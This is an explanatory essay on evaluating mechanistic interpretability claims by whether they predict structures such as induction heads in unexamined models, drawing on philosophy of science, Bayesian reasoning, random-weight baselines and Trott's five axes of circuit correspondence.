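# Judging interpretability claims by their predictions about other models

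## What an interpretability claim says about one model and about others

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining the computation inside it. They usually break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and then test the proposal (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). They normally do this on one network or a few, but often state the result in terms that cover many more. One way to judge the wider claim is to use it to predict what is inside a network that nobody has examined, and then examine that network.

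In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) defines a model instance as one network with a particular architecture, starting weights and training data. Two instances may differ only in their seed, the random number that sets the starting weights and often the order of the data. These instances usually perform about equally well, but their final weights look nothing alike when compared directly.

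### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. It turns each input token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running vector, the residual stream, as a shared channel that every layer reads from and adds its result to.

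The layers are of two kinds, attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel and move information from one token position to another. Each head computes a query at the current position and a key at every position up to and including that one. When the query matches a key well, the head attends strongly to that key's position and brings over some of the information stored there. An MLP layer is made of neurons and processes each position separately.

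The residual stream is awkward to compare across models because an engineer could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that touches it, and get a model that behaves identically but has different numbers throughout. So there is no reason to expect the seventh coordinate in one model to correspond to the seventh in another. Trott points out that the numbering of heads within a layer is just as arbitrary.

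A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations, the numbers it computes for a given input. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the token "dog", whose features might include "animal" and "pet". Single neurons are often poor units of study because one neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To find better units, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers who already have a property in mind can instead train a probe, a simple classifier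 that reads the property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

Researchers intervene on a model's internal activations to find out which ones affect its output. Ablation switches a component off, for instance by replacing its output with zeros or with its average. Activation patching runs the model three times, first on "The capital city of France is", then on "The capital city of Italy is", and then on the France prompt again with one component's activation copied from the Italy run. If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, that component carried information that affected the answer. A steering direction is a vector that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Researchers use tools like these to identify circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out a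 task.

### The induction head, found in one model

Elhage and colleagues analyzed a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers, and found heads that continue repeated text. Suppose the text contains "Mr D|urs|ley" and later reaches "Mr D" again. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it, so at the position of "urs" it writes that the previous token was "D". At the second "D", a head in the second layer forms a query for "D", which matches the key at "urs", and the head raises the logit of "urs". This second head is called an induction head because it finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed.

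The researchers then fed the model random tokens, repeated three times, so that knowing which words usually go together was no help. The heads still attended to the right places. The researchers also checked the weights. If the account is right, the matrix that matches queries to keys should favour identical tokens, and the matrix that writes the output should raise the logit of whatever token the head attends to. Every induction head scored near the extreme on both counts. Elhage and colleagues worried that this check might be circular, since they had first noticed these heads by their strong connection to the first layer. But the check could have failed, because a strong connection could just as well have favoured mismatched tokens.

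### Three claims that sound alike

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that head L15H0 in Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, has an induction score of 0.94, the highest of the model's 208 heads. This is a claim of the form "this model contains X". Anyone with the weights can check it, but it implies nothing about other networks. More evidence of the same sort, such as a careful ablation of L15H0, would strengthen the claim, but only for Gemma-2-2B.

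Unlike a claim about one model, a claim that "models of this kind contain X" covers a set of models, which is its scope. An example is the claim that transformers with at least two attention layers, trained on ordinary text, contain induction heads. This is a claim about every such transformer, including those nobody has examined.

"Training under these conditions produces X" commits them to more, because it names what brings the structure about and therefore also where the structure should be missing. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small language models under many settings and fitted a formula for the moment when induction heads form:

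$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Here *U* is the number of training updates, *B* the number of text sequences in each batch and *C* the number of tokens in each sequence. Model size made no significant difference. For batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or roughly 46 million tokens of text, which anyone who trains such a model can check. Predicted and observed values correlated at .986, but that figure mostly measures how well the formula describes runs the researchers had already seen. They also found that no induction heads form when sequences have 16 tokens or fewer, or when a repeated token is too rarely followed by the same token as before.

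The conditions under which a result was found are part of the claim. In Aoyama and colleagues' experiments on natural text, induction heads formed after fewer updates when the sequences were longer. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a simplified task with a modified transformer and found that the time to emergence grows with the square of the sequence length. These results need not conflict, because longer stretches of natural text contain more repetitions to learn from, while in a bare retrieval task extra length mainly adds distractors. But anyone who applied either result to transformers in general would make the wrong prediction for the other setting.

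Researchers easily move from one of the three claims to another. Elhage and colleagues analyse a single two-layer model and then write about what "small two-layer attention-only transformers" do, noting that the pattern holds often, though not always. Sharkey and colleagues see a similar problem across the field. Most researchers study only transformers, so they cannot separate what is specific to transformers from what is general. Trott argues that researchers mostly want general laws, but that most of what they have is case studies. Case studies are respectable work as long as readers don't treat them as general laws.

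### The induction head as a prediction

A prediction about a new transformer that nobody has examined cannot identify a head by number, because the numbering is arbitrary. It can instead use the two-part test for induction heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). When a random sequence of tokens is shown twice, an induction head attends from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first, and its output raises that token's logit. The prediction might be that at least one head will pass both parts at a stated score, and that ablating the heads that pass will damage the model's ability to repeat sequences far more than ablating the same number of other heads.

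The stated score needs a null, meaning the result the same measurement gives when the mechanism is absent. With fifty random tokens shown twice, a head that spread its attention evenly would score a little over 0.01. That baseline is too low, because the best of several hundred heads will beat the average by luck. The best head in an untrained copy of the model is a fairer comparison. For the ablation prediction, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the removal of random heads as a null. Models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on a sequence-prediction task without their induction heads, while removing equally many random heads did little. A model of 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance, so a prediction of "falls to chance" would have been wrong for that model.

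Test results also depend on the input. On generic text, attention head L15H0 in Gemma-2-2B ranked 203rd of 208 on the survey's measure of activity. A researcher who tested only such text might have counted the prediction as failed when the head was just inactive on that input.

The prediction fails if no head passes the attention test. If some heads pass but removing them does no more harm than removing random heads, the structure exists but doesn't do the job. Olsson and colleagues saw no induction heads in ordinary one-layer models, which fits the mechanism, since one head has to feed another. A clear induction head in such a model would also count against their account. They then altered the architecture so that each key could blend in the previous token's key, which makes the first head unnecessary. One-layer models should then show the improvement in prediction that normally comes with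 induction heads, and they did. This is a proper forecast about altered models, but the paper presents it together with the result, so a reader cannot tell which came first.

A prediction about another model is harder to score when the model behaves as predicted but uses a different mechanism. In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied hybrid models, which mix ordinary attention with either recurrent layers (these keep a running summary of the text) or attention limited to a short window. The recurrent or short-window layers put the previous token's identity into the key. In Qwen3.5-4B, the researchers disrupted that step and then restored only the key in the next attention layer, which recovered 98.3 percent of the lost preference for the right answer. The prediction that a previous-token attention head feeds an induction head therefore fails in this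 model, but the prediction that the key carries the previous token's identity holds.

Cheng and colleagues also built small models that recalled well while hardly using this route, because the recurrent layer retrieved the answer directly. Good recall therefore doesn't confirm a prediction that a model uses the circuit. Even some ordinary transformers could pass the attention test by using a second algorithm that works on token positions, as Elhage and colleagues note. Whoever writes the prediction has to decide beforehand how much must match between models. Trott splits this into five questions, ranging from a circuit's function to its place in the network.

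### Where the universality hypothesis came from

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. All four reached between 58.65 and 58.84 percent accuracy. For each unit in one network, the researchers looked for the unit in another whose activations correlated with it most closely over a large set of images. In the first layer, the best pairs correlated at nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3, so some features appeared in more than one network while others had no counterpart. Groups of units often covered the same small subspace in two networks even though the individual units differed. The researchers suggest that one network might use six filters to represent human faces and another five, which would leave one filter without a match.

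Five years later Olah and colleagues stated the suspicion as a conjecture, the universality hypothesis: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." It was the last of three deliberately speculative claims, which they modelled on three early claims about biological cells. The third claim about cells turned out to be badly wrong. Their evidence was that two kinds of unit appeared in four image classifiers of different design: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. Curve detectors respond to curved edges at a particular angle. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and coarse pattern on the other, which often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background.

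Olah and colleagues called this evidence "anecdotal". It concerned simple features from early layers, and they had not shown that the same weights connect matching features in each model, which the claim about circuits requires. They were not satisfied with correlations like those of Li and colleagues either, since a fur detector and a dog-body detector will correlate even though they detect different things. A successful prediction would have impressed them, where a feature unknown to biologists was found first in artificial networks and then in brains.

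If the hypothesis holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of features and look for its entries in every new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to investigate each model from scratch, as Rai and colleagues also stress.

### Four kinds of evidence

Li and colleagues and Olah and colleagues both offer comparison after the fact, since they examined all the networks before stating what the networks share. Of the four kinds of evidence in this field, this kind is the least able to show that a claim is wrong, because anyone who searches several networks for common structure will probably find some and can word the claim to fit. Researchers can still learn from such a comparison when they report what didn't match, as Li and colleagues did with their unmatched units.

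Transferring a tool through a fitted map is a riskier test. A researcher builds a tool, such as a probe or a steering direction, on one model and transfers it to a second through a map fitted on the second model's activations. The tool may then fail on inputs that weren't used to fit the map. But a flexible map can hide large differences between the models, and fitting it requires first collecting data from inside the second model.

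In a replication, the researcher repeats a published analysis on a new model without the mapping and without fixing a forecast in advance. In a small example, the Gemma-2-2B survey reran an analysis of GPT-2, and four induction heads again appeared among the top fifteen, though they might not have. The weakness of replication is that a researcher whose first attempt disappoints can try another layer or a lower threshold, or publish nothing. A replication in which the researcher used much of this freedom may be worth less than a transfer through a tightly restricted map, so the order of these two is only a rule of thumb.

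A blind prediction is a statement about a model's internals that someone commits to before anyone has examined them. If the statement includes its test and pass mark, the forecaster cannot adjust the claim or the standard to fit the results. Outsiders can confirm that the prediction came first if the forecaster preregistered it by putting the prediction, test and pass mark in a dated public record before the data existed or anyone had seen them. A blind prediction can still be a safe one. It is by now fairly safe to predict that some head in a new transformer will pass the induction test, but a prediction that this will first happen near update 2,800 would be much more likely to fail.

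## Why a correct prediction about an unexamined model counts as evidence

Suppose two researchers publish the same claim about how a family of models works, supported by the same measurements. One wrote the claim down before measuring anything, while the other worded it afterward to fit the results. Philosophers of science call the first case prediction and the second accommodation, and they have argued since the 1840s about whether the difference matters. Predictivists hold that predicted evidence confirms a theory more strongly than accommodated evidence does.

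### Prediction and accommodation

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell thought that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance and must be true. That is too strong, since Ptolemaic astronomers made successful new predictions while wrongly placing the earth at the centre of the universe. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later gave the sceptics a better argument. He held that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that all the support comes from that reason and the data, not from the timing. On this view it hardly matters that readers can't tell whether Olsson and colleagues made their forecast about altered one-layer transformers before or after the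 experiment, because the paper gives their reason for expecting the result.

Facts used to build a hypothesis can also support it. Ronald Giere took the extreme view that they give it no support, because they never had a chance to refute it. Colin Howson's counterexample is an urn with an unknown proportion of black tickets. Someone draws a large number of tickets and proposes that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion drawn. The data produced this hypothesis and also support it very well. Many interpretability results are like this. For example, the induction score of head L15H0 in Gemma-2-2B comes straight from measurements on that head, so people can believe it without testing a prediction.

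Deborah Mayo explains why forming a hypothesis after seeing the data is harmless in the urn case but not in some others. She calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. A badly wrong guess about the urn would almost certainly clash with a large sample. Mayo contrasts this with a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. With so many pairs, some will correlate by chance, so a researcher who presents the strongest correlations as hypotheses after finding them has not tested them severely. Someone who searches hundreds of attention heads, or thousands of SAE features, for one that responds to a chosen concept is doing much the same thing.

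The most famous argument for predictivism comes from Patrick Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988). Maher imagines a person who watches 99 coin flips, recites the apparently random results, and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 results before the first flip, including heads on the last, and gets the first 99 right. Both predictions of heads come with a list that fits the same 99 results, but almost everyone would rather bet with the person who called the flips in advance. Guessing 99 flips correctly by luck is extremely unlikely, so that person presumably has a reliable method.

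Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 flips alternate strictly between heads and tails. There is then little reason to trust one person over the other, because anyone can see the pattern. Lange concludes that prediction matters when the facts look like an arbitrary list, where confirming one item is no evidence for the next. A list of thirty heads that matter for some task in one model, with no account of why it should be those thirty, is like the random flips. The induction circuit is more like the alternating flips, since one head produces information that the other uses.

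In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, John Worrall again argues that whether data support a theory depends on whether the theorist needed them to fill in an open part of it, not on whether the data or the theory came first. Astronomers knew about the odd drift in Mercury's orbit before Einstein began working on gravity, but he didn't need it to construct general relativity, so it supports the theory. The wave theory of light, by contrast, leaves the wavelength of sodium light open. A physicist who works out that wavelength from a pattern of light and dark fringes can't also count those fringes as support for the wave theory. The fringes support that particular wavelength if the wave theory is right.

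The formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted for the emergence of induction heads has three constants, which they set using data from training runs. Those runs support the constants' values if the formula has the right form, but they are weaker evidence for the form itself. A new run at an unusual batch size would test the form. On Worrall's view, an old run would test it equally well if nobody had used that run in the fitting.

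If a reader knew everything a researcher had done, the date of a prediction would add no information, but readers never know that much. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, discuss a scientist who pretends to have predicted data she already had. This looks like cheating, and the natural explanation is that she is claiming more support than she has. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober worry in particular about overfitting, where a theory matches the random noise in the data as well as the pattern. A successful prediction is a sign that the theorist hasn't overfitted, which readers need unless they can inspect the competing theories and count their adjustable parts. Few people dispute this weaker view, that successful prediction is a sign of a theory's other virtues.

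### Why predictivists of every kind can support preregistration

In *Preregistration and Predictivism*, Choi finds a reason to want preregistration in each of the main versions of predictivism. Anyone who agrees with Giere needs a way to tell real predictions from accommodations presented as predictions. Anyone who agrees with Maher wants to know how often a researcher's method succeeds. Published papers overstate this because many failures never reach a journal, whereas a public registry includes them. Choi illustrates Lange's concern with an imagined paper that reports twenty coin flips in perfect alternation. The preregistered plan was for 35 flips, and the full sequence has no pattern. For Mayo, a plan made in advance lets outsiders judge how severe the test was.

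Worrall's view seems the hardest to square with giving weight to advance predictions, since he cares about logic and not about dates. Choi answers that in a mature science anyone can see which parts of a theory had to be filled in from the data, while in a young one it is easy to find a theoretical reason for almost any choice afterwards. Interpretability is young in this sense. A researcher who finds a feature in layer 9 and nothing in layer 14 can easily explain why layer 9 was the natural place to look. A dated plan that names the layer in advance removes the doubt about whether the choice came from the theory or from the result.

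Choi doesn't claim that preregistration has been shown to work in practice. Researchers often depart from their plans, and by one estimate close to half of the preregistrations on a large repository never lead to a publication. A journal also retracted a study that had credited preregistration with making findings more replicable. The evidence is better for Registered Reports, where a journal accepts a study for publication before the researchers collect any data. These contain fewer positive results than ordinary papers, which suggests that they also contain fewer false positives.

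Finnur Dellsén argues that data a theory was built to fit are more trustworthy than data it predicted, because a researcher who has made no prediction has little motive to tamper with the data. Choi replies that a fixed analysis plan removes much of the opportunity to tamper. In interpretability, tampering is even less of a worry when the model's weights are public, because anyone can repeat the measurement.

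### What a pass is worth in numbers

Take a researcher who has found a circuit in one model and claims that every model of its kind contains it. The rival possibility is that the researcher fitted the claim to that one model. Suppose the general claim starts with a probability of 0.2, and the researcher predicts that an unexamined model will pass a stated test. If the claim is general, the model passes with probability 0.9, since even a good test sometimes misses what is there. If the claim was fitted to one model, the new model still passes with probability 0.3. These numbers are invented, but Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the general claim after a pass:

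$$P(\text{general} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.18}{0.42} \approx 0.43$$

After a failure, the same calculation gives 0.02/0.58, or about 0.03. One pass more than doubles the claim's probability but still leaves it below one half.

If the test were easier, so that the new model would pass 0.85 of the time even if the researcher had fitted the claim to the old one, a pass would raise the claim's probability only to 0.18/0.86, or about 0.21, barely higher than before the test. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two pass rates, which was 3 for the harder test and is about 1.06 for the easier one. A correct prediction is therefore weak evidence if the measurement would probably have come out the same without the claimed mechanism.

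The formula contains no date, as Keynes and Worrall would expect. But the 0.3 depends on how much freedom the researcher had. Suppose the researcher tries five layers and reports only one that passed. If each layer has an independent 0.3 chance of passing by accident, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, and the pass raises the claim's probability only to about 0.23. A reader who doesn't know about the other layers will still calculate 0.43. This is the practical reason to name the layer in advance, as researchers do in a proper blind test.

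### The dead salmon

In practice, researchers have to measure how often the null passes. In 2009, neuroscientists demonstrated why by putting a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

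Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has a similar problem with deeper causes. Their counterpart to the dead fish is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. They collect reports that probes, SAEs, circuit-finding methods and saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most) produce plausible explanations of such networks.

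They also ran the comparison themselves on BERT, an early transformer language model. At each layer they trained a linear probe to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and the probes did far better than guessing at every layer. Then they gave BERT new random weights twenty times and trained the same kind of probe on each copy. At no layer was the trained model's probe accuracy statistically distinguishable from that of the random copies. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a probe can still pick up traces of the words in the review.

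Other findings held up in part. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies, but only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, probes for the latitude and longitude of places beat a random baseline in the final layers, although the vectors entering the first layer already contained some of the geographic information.

To run the test, a researcher applies one method to the trained network and to *B* randomised networks, scores each explanation, and calculates

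$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

With twenty randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all twenty to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. Someone who predicted that sentiment probes would beat guessing at every layer of BERT would have been right but would have learned nothing about how training changed BERT.

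Méloux and colleagues say that beating a random network is a very low bar. They also propose that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating which questions about the network it should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors, and reporting how uncertain it is. They expect the uncertainty to be large in many cases, because incompatible explanations often fit equally well. If either of two pathways in a network is enough for the task, a circuit with only one of them passes the usual checks, whichever one it is. Researchers can't choose between the two circuits by taking more measurements of the same kind, and they can't use those measurements to predict which pathway another network will have.

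### New inputs, new interventions and new models

Several researchers have called for interpretability claims to make predictions, but not all of them mean predictions about other models. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. By "predictive" they mean that a researcher who understands a model's internals should be able to say which inputs it will get wrong before anyone sees it fail.

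Lee and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show why it is hard to tell what a neuron responds to. In the training data for a translation model, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words could be responding to "doctor" or to "male", and inputs that resemble the training data can't show which. Whether the neuron is evidence of bias depends on the answer. They also cite a real case, in which researchers used text formatted as chat to identify a feature connected with refusing harmful requests, and the feature failed to generalise to ordinary web text in the same model.

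The induction head shows that success at predicting a model's behavior on new inputs or under new interventions does not guarantee success at predicting what other models contain. A researcher who has studied L15H0 in Gemma-2-2B can predict how it will behave on a new input, such as a repeated sequence that nobody has tried. They can also predict the effect of a new intervention, such as that ablating an earlier head will stop L15H0 from finding the right position. Even if both kinds of prediction succeeded every time, they would not show whether a model from another company contains such a head. Conversely, a forecaster could have been right about the induction head in the hybrid models that Cheng and colleagues studied but wrong about what feeds it.

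Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that findings will generalise reliably only if researchers state their causal assumptions. They want each claim to specify the quantity it is about, the interventions that bear on it, and the rival explanations that fit the evidence equally well. In their running example, if activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, this shows only that refusal can be read from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer has a causal effect under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that it will hold up against a new kind of jailbreak. To say what would have happened on one prompt, a researcher also needs a model of what stays fixed when the activation changes.

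Their pilot study suggests that researchers often skip these distinctions. They used language models as annotators to compare 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims allowed a stronger reading than the method supports, for instance when a paper reports the effect of patching some components and then calls them "the circuit". The annotators agreed only moderately on how strong the wording was, and the study did not check whether the findings were correct.

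Correct predictions across models don't fix this kind of mismatch. If a probe detects refusal in the middle layers of ten new models, as forecast, the researcher has ten correlations but no evidence that any of the models uses the information. Joshi and colleagues address the move to new models under the name transportability. Suppose someone finds a steering direction that makes GPT-4 more honest on certain prompts. Whether it works on other prompts or in other models depends on how those differ from the original setting. Causal inference offers formal tools for working that out, but interpretability researchers have mostly not adopted them. In practice, a forecaster would have to list the differences between the old model and the new one, such as size, training data and architecture, and explain why the mechanism shouldn't depend on them.

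Neel Nanda and colleagues are less strict. They would choose a measurable task as a proxy for the real goal and judge interpretability methods by whether they help with that task. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on the proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. On their view, practical tests need a good null as much as theoretical ones do.

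### Objections to the standard

An engineer who has to find out why one deployed model leaks customer data doesn't need a law about transformers. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say that the intermediate steps of a faithful explanation must closely match one model's activations, layer by layer, over one distribution of data. This definition suits the engineer. They also require explanations to be falsifiable, but the definition doesn't involve other models. A claim that "this model contains X" can be true and useful while holding nowhere else, so failing in a model it never covered is no reason to reject it. Researchers can still test it on new inputs and with new interventions. But it may not apply for long, because once the company retrains the model, the old explanation is only a prediction about the new one.

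For the same reason, a failed prediction about another model lowers the probability of the local claim less than that of the general one. In the earlier example, suppose the 0.8 is split into 0.6 for "true of the original model only" and 0.2 for "wrong even there", and the new model passes with probability 0.3 in both cases. A failure then lowers the probability of the general claim from 0.20 to 0.03, while the probability that the claim is true of the original model falls only from 0.80 to 0.76.

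How researchers respond to the failure matters more. They can always narrow the claim's scope to exclude the model that failed the prediction. Karl Popper called such a revision ad hoc if nobody can test it independently of the problem it solves. A better revision adds a condition that researchers can check in other models, such as the minimum sequence length that Aoyama and colleagues found for induction heads.

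Another objection is that language models are not independent tests. Developers train them on overlapping text, borrow one another's architectures and sometimes train one model on another's outputs. With the numbers above, two independent passes would raise the probability of the general claim to 0.69, and three would raise it to 0.87. But if the second new model is so similar to the first that it passes whenever the first does, the second pass adds no evidence and the probability stays at 0.43. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar requirement from Alai, that a new fact must differ in kind from the facts used to build the theory.

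Whether a model is a good test of a claim depends on the claim's scope. Training one model with ten different random seeds can test whether a finding holds across seeds, but it provides little evidence about transformers in general. If the claim is that a certain kind of training data produces the structure, a useful test is to examine a model trained without that data.

The objection about artefacts is harder to answer, because more replication makes the problem worse. SAEs can find features that look interpretable even in transformers with random weights. A prediction that an SAE will find such features in the next model will therefore probably be correct, and each success will make the wrong conclusion look better supported. Testing more trained models doesn't help, because the prediction succeeds just as often in models with random weights. Running the same test on a random-weight version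 of each target model exposes this kind of artefact.

Comparing a trained model with random copies of it won't expose an artefact that appears only in trained networks. A probe for honesty might be detecting a formal tone that accompanies honest answers in the researcher's examples. It would then still do better on any trained model that had learned to represent tone than on that model's random copies. To catch this, the researcher needs examples of honest answers in an informal tone and dishonest answers in a formal one. It also helps to test a trained network that should lack the claimed mechanism, such as an ordinary one-layer transformer for induction heads.

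## Deciding whether two models share a mechanism

Nobody can score a prediction that a new model will contain "the same circuit" as an old one until the forecaster has said what counts as the same. Trott gives a made-up example in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, a blog post about his paper. A researcher reports that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M, a very small open language model, link adjectives to the nouns they describe. If someone retrains Pythia-14M with another random seed, we have no reason to expect the same two heads to link adjectives to nouns again. The researcher presumably intends a broader claim but hasn't stated it.

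### Why component labels don't carry over

Neuron numbers are arbitrary because the order of the neurons makes no difference to what an MLP layer computes. For an input vector *x*, the layer's output is

$$W_2\,\phi(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$$

where *φ* is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately. Each neuron has one row of $W_1$, one entry of $b_1$ and one column of $W_2$. An engineer who swaps neurons 5 and 9 in all three places gets exactly the same output as before. A layer with only 20 neurons already has 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, equivalent orderings, and nothing in training favours one of them.

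Heads are interchangeable for a similar reason. An attention layer adds up its heads' outputs, so reordering the heads doesn't change the result, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows. The weights inside each head can also change without affecting what it computes. The attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, so an engineer can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and adjust the key matrix to cancel the change. It therefore makes little sense to compare two models' query matrices directly, although comparing the products can make sense. Many recent models allow fewer of these changes because they rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their position in the text, and the changes must still cancel after the rotations.

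An engineer can rotate the whole residual stream without changing the model's behaviour. In many transformers, each layer first rescales the stream's vector to a standard length (RMSNorm). Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so the result is the same whether the rotation comes before or after the rescaling. *ARO* (2026) describes how the matrices that write to the stream absorb the rotation and the matrices that read from it absorb the reverse. Neurons can't be rotated this way, because *φ* acts on each one separately and a rotation would mix them. So it can make sense to ask what a single neuron responds to, but a single coordinate of the residual stream is no more meaningful than any other direction.

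Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that one head computes exactly the same thing as two heads with the same attention pattern that each write a share of its output. A forecast of "exactly two previous-token heads" could therefore fail in a model that does the same computation with three. It is safer to predict "at least one", or to predict the combined effect of all the heads that pass a test. Layer numbers are different because layer 3 reads what layer 2 wrote, so the two layers can't simply be swapped.

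If two seeds of a model differed only in these arbitrary ways, researchers could undo the differences and make the networks match. Theus and colleagues tried this with independently trained GPT-2 models and with vision transformers, which process images. They estimated one rotation for the residual stream, a reordering of the neurons in each layer and a matching of the heads. Then they moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measured the loss (the prediction error) along the way. After alignment, they found paths on which the loss rose little or not at all. Reordering alone often left a region of higher loss in the middle.

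This evidence comes from a fitted map, though a fairly restricted one, because most of the allowed changes leave each model's function intact. One variant relaxed that requirement and let a neuron in one model match a blend of neurons in the other. The map was also fitted using both models, and in one version the alignment was trained to make the loss low. A low loss at the midpoint measures performance, so it doesn't establish that matched heads do the same job. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) goes further and proposes that models with the same architecture but different seeds compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream.

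### Five ways for circuits to correspond

Neuroscientists faced a version of this problem earlier, because no two brains have the same cells in the same places. They match cells by function, connections, gene expression or time of development. Trott proposes five similar axes for circuits in language models. The sample predictions here apply these axes to induction heads in a transformer that nobody has examined.

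| Axis | What has to match | Sample prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | Some heads will pass the induction test, and ablating them will harm the copying of repeated text more than ablating random heads |
| Developmental | When it forms in training | These heads will first pass the test before the model has seen 5 billion tokens |
| Positional | Where it sits | The highest-scoring head will be in the middle third of the layers |
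| Relational | What it connects to | A previous-token head in an earlier layer will supply the information it needs |
| Configurational | The shape of its weights or activations | Its weight products will fall in a region that known induction heads occupy and other heads don't |

Trott thinks function is the only axis on which two circuits must match to count as doing the same thing. Matches on the other axes add confidence and show more precisely how far a finding extends. He says induction heads already correspond on four of the five axes, and he knows of no work on the configurational axis. Any comparison on that axis must first account for the symmetries, for example by aligning the two residual streams and then comparing the product of the query and key matrices.

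Two models can match on one axis and differ on another. In the hybrid models that Cheng and colleagues studied, the functional prediction succeeds but the relational one fails, because another kind of layer performs the function of the previous-token head. If a forecaster asks only whether the circuit is "there", people will end up arguing about what "there" means. It is better to score each axis separately and to say beforehand which ones the claim needs. Even then, the answer can depend on how abstractly researchers describe the mechanism, as it does for small networks that learn arithmetic.

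### When previous-token heads form, and where

Trott tested two of the axes on the simplest useful head he could think of, the previous-token head. He used the Pythia models because their developers released nine seeds at each of several sizes, along with snapshots from training. He examined all nine seeds at 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, a total of 36 model instances, at 16 checkpoints each. The test text was ten English stories of about a thousand words each. For every head, he measured the share of each token's attention that went to the token just before it, excluding the first token in each sentence, and averaged these shares. A head that always put all its attention on the previous token would score 1. He then kept the score of the best head for each model at each checkpoint.

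The best score began to climb at around 1,000 training steps in nearly every case, or about 2 billion tokens into the full run of 300 billion. A single smooth curve that took only the logarithm of the training step as input accounted for 95 percent of the variation across all four model sizes (R² = 0.95). The rise correlated on average at 0.99 between two seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models started a little earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher scores. Aoyama and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant effect of model size on when induction heads form, so the timing of one kind of head may not predict the timing of another.

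Those correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that start low, rise once and stay high will correlate well, even if one rises later. The onset is better evidence, although the fitted curve puts it anywhere between 512 and 2,000 steps. Trott also fitted the curve to all 36 instances at once, so the study is a comparison after the fact. It could easily become a blind prediction if someone used the trend with model size to write down the onset and peak for a larger Pythia model before measuring them.

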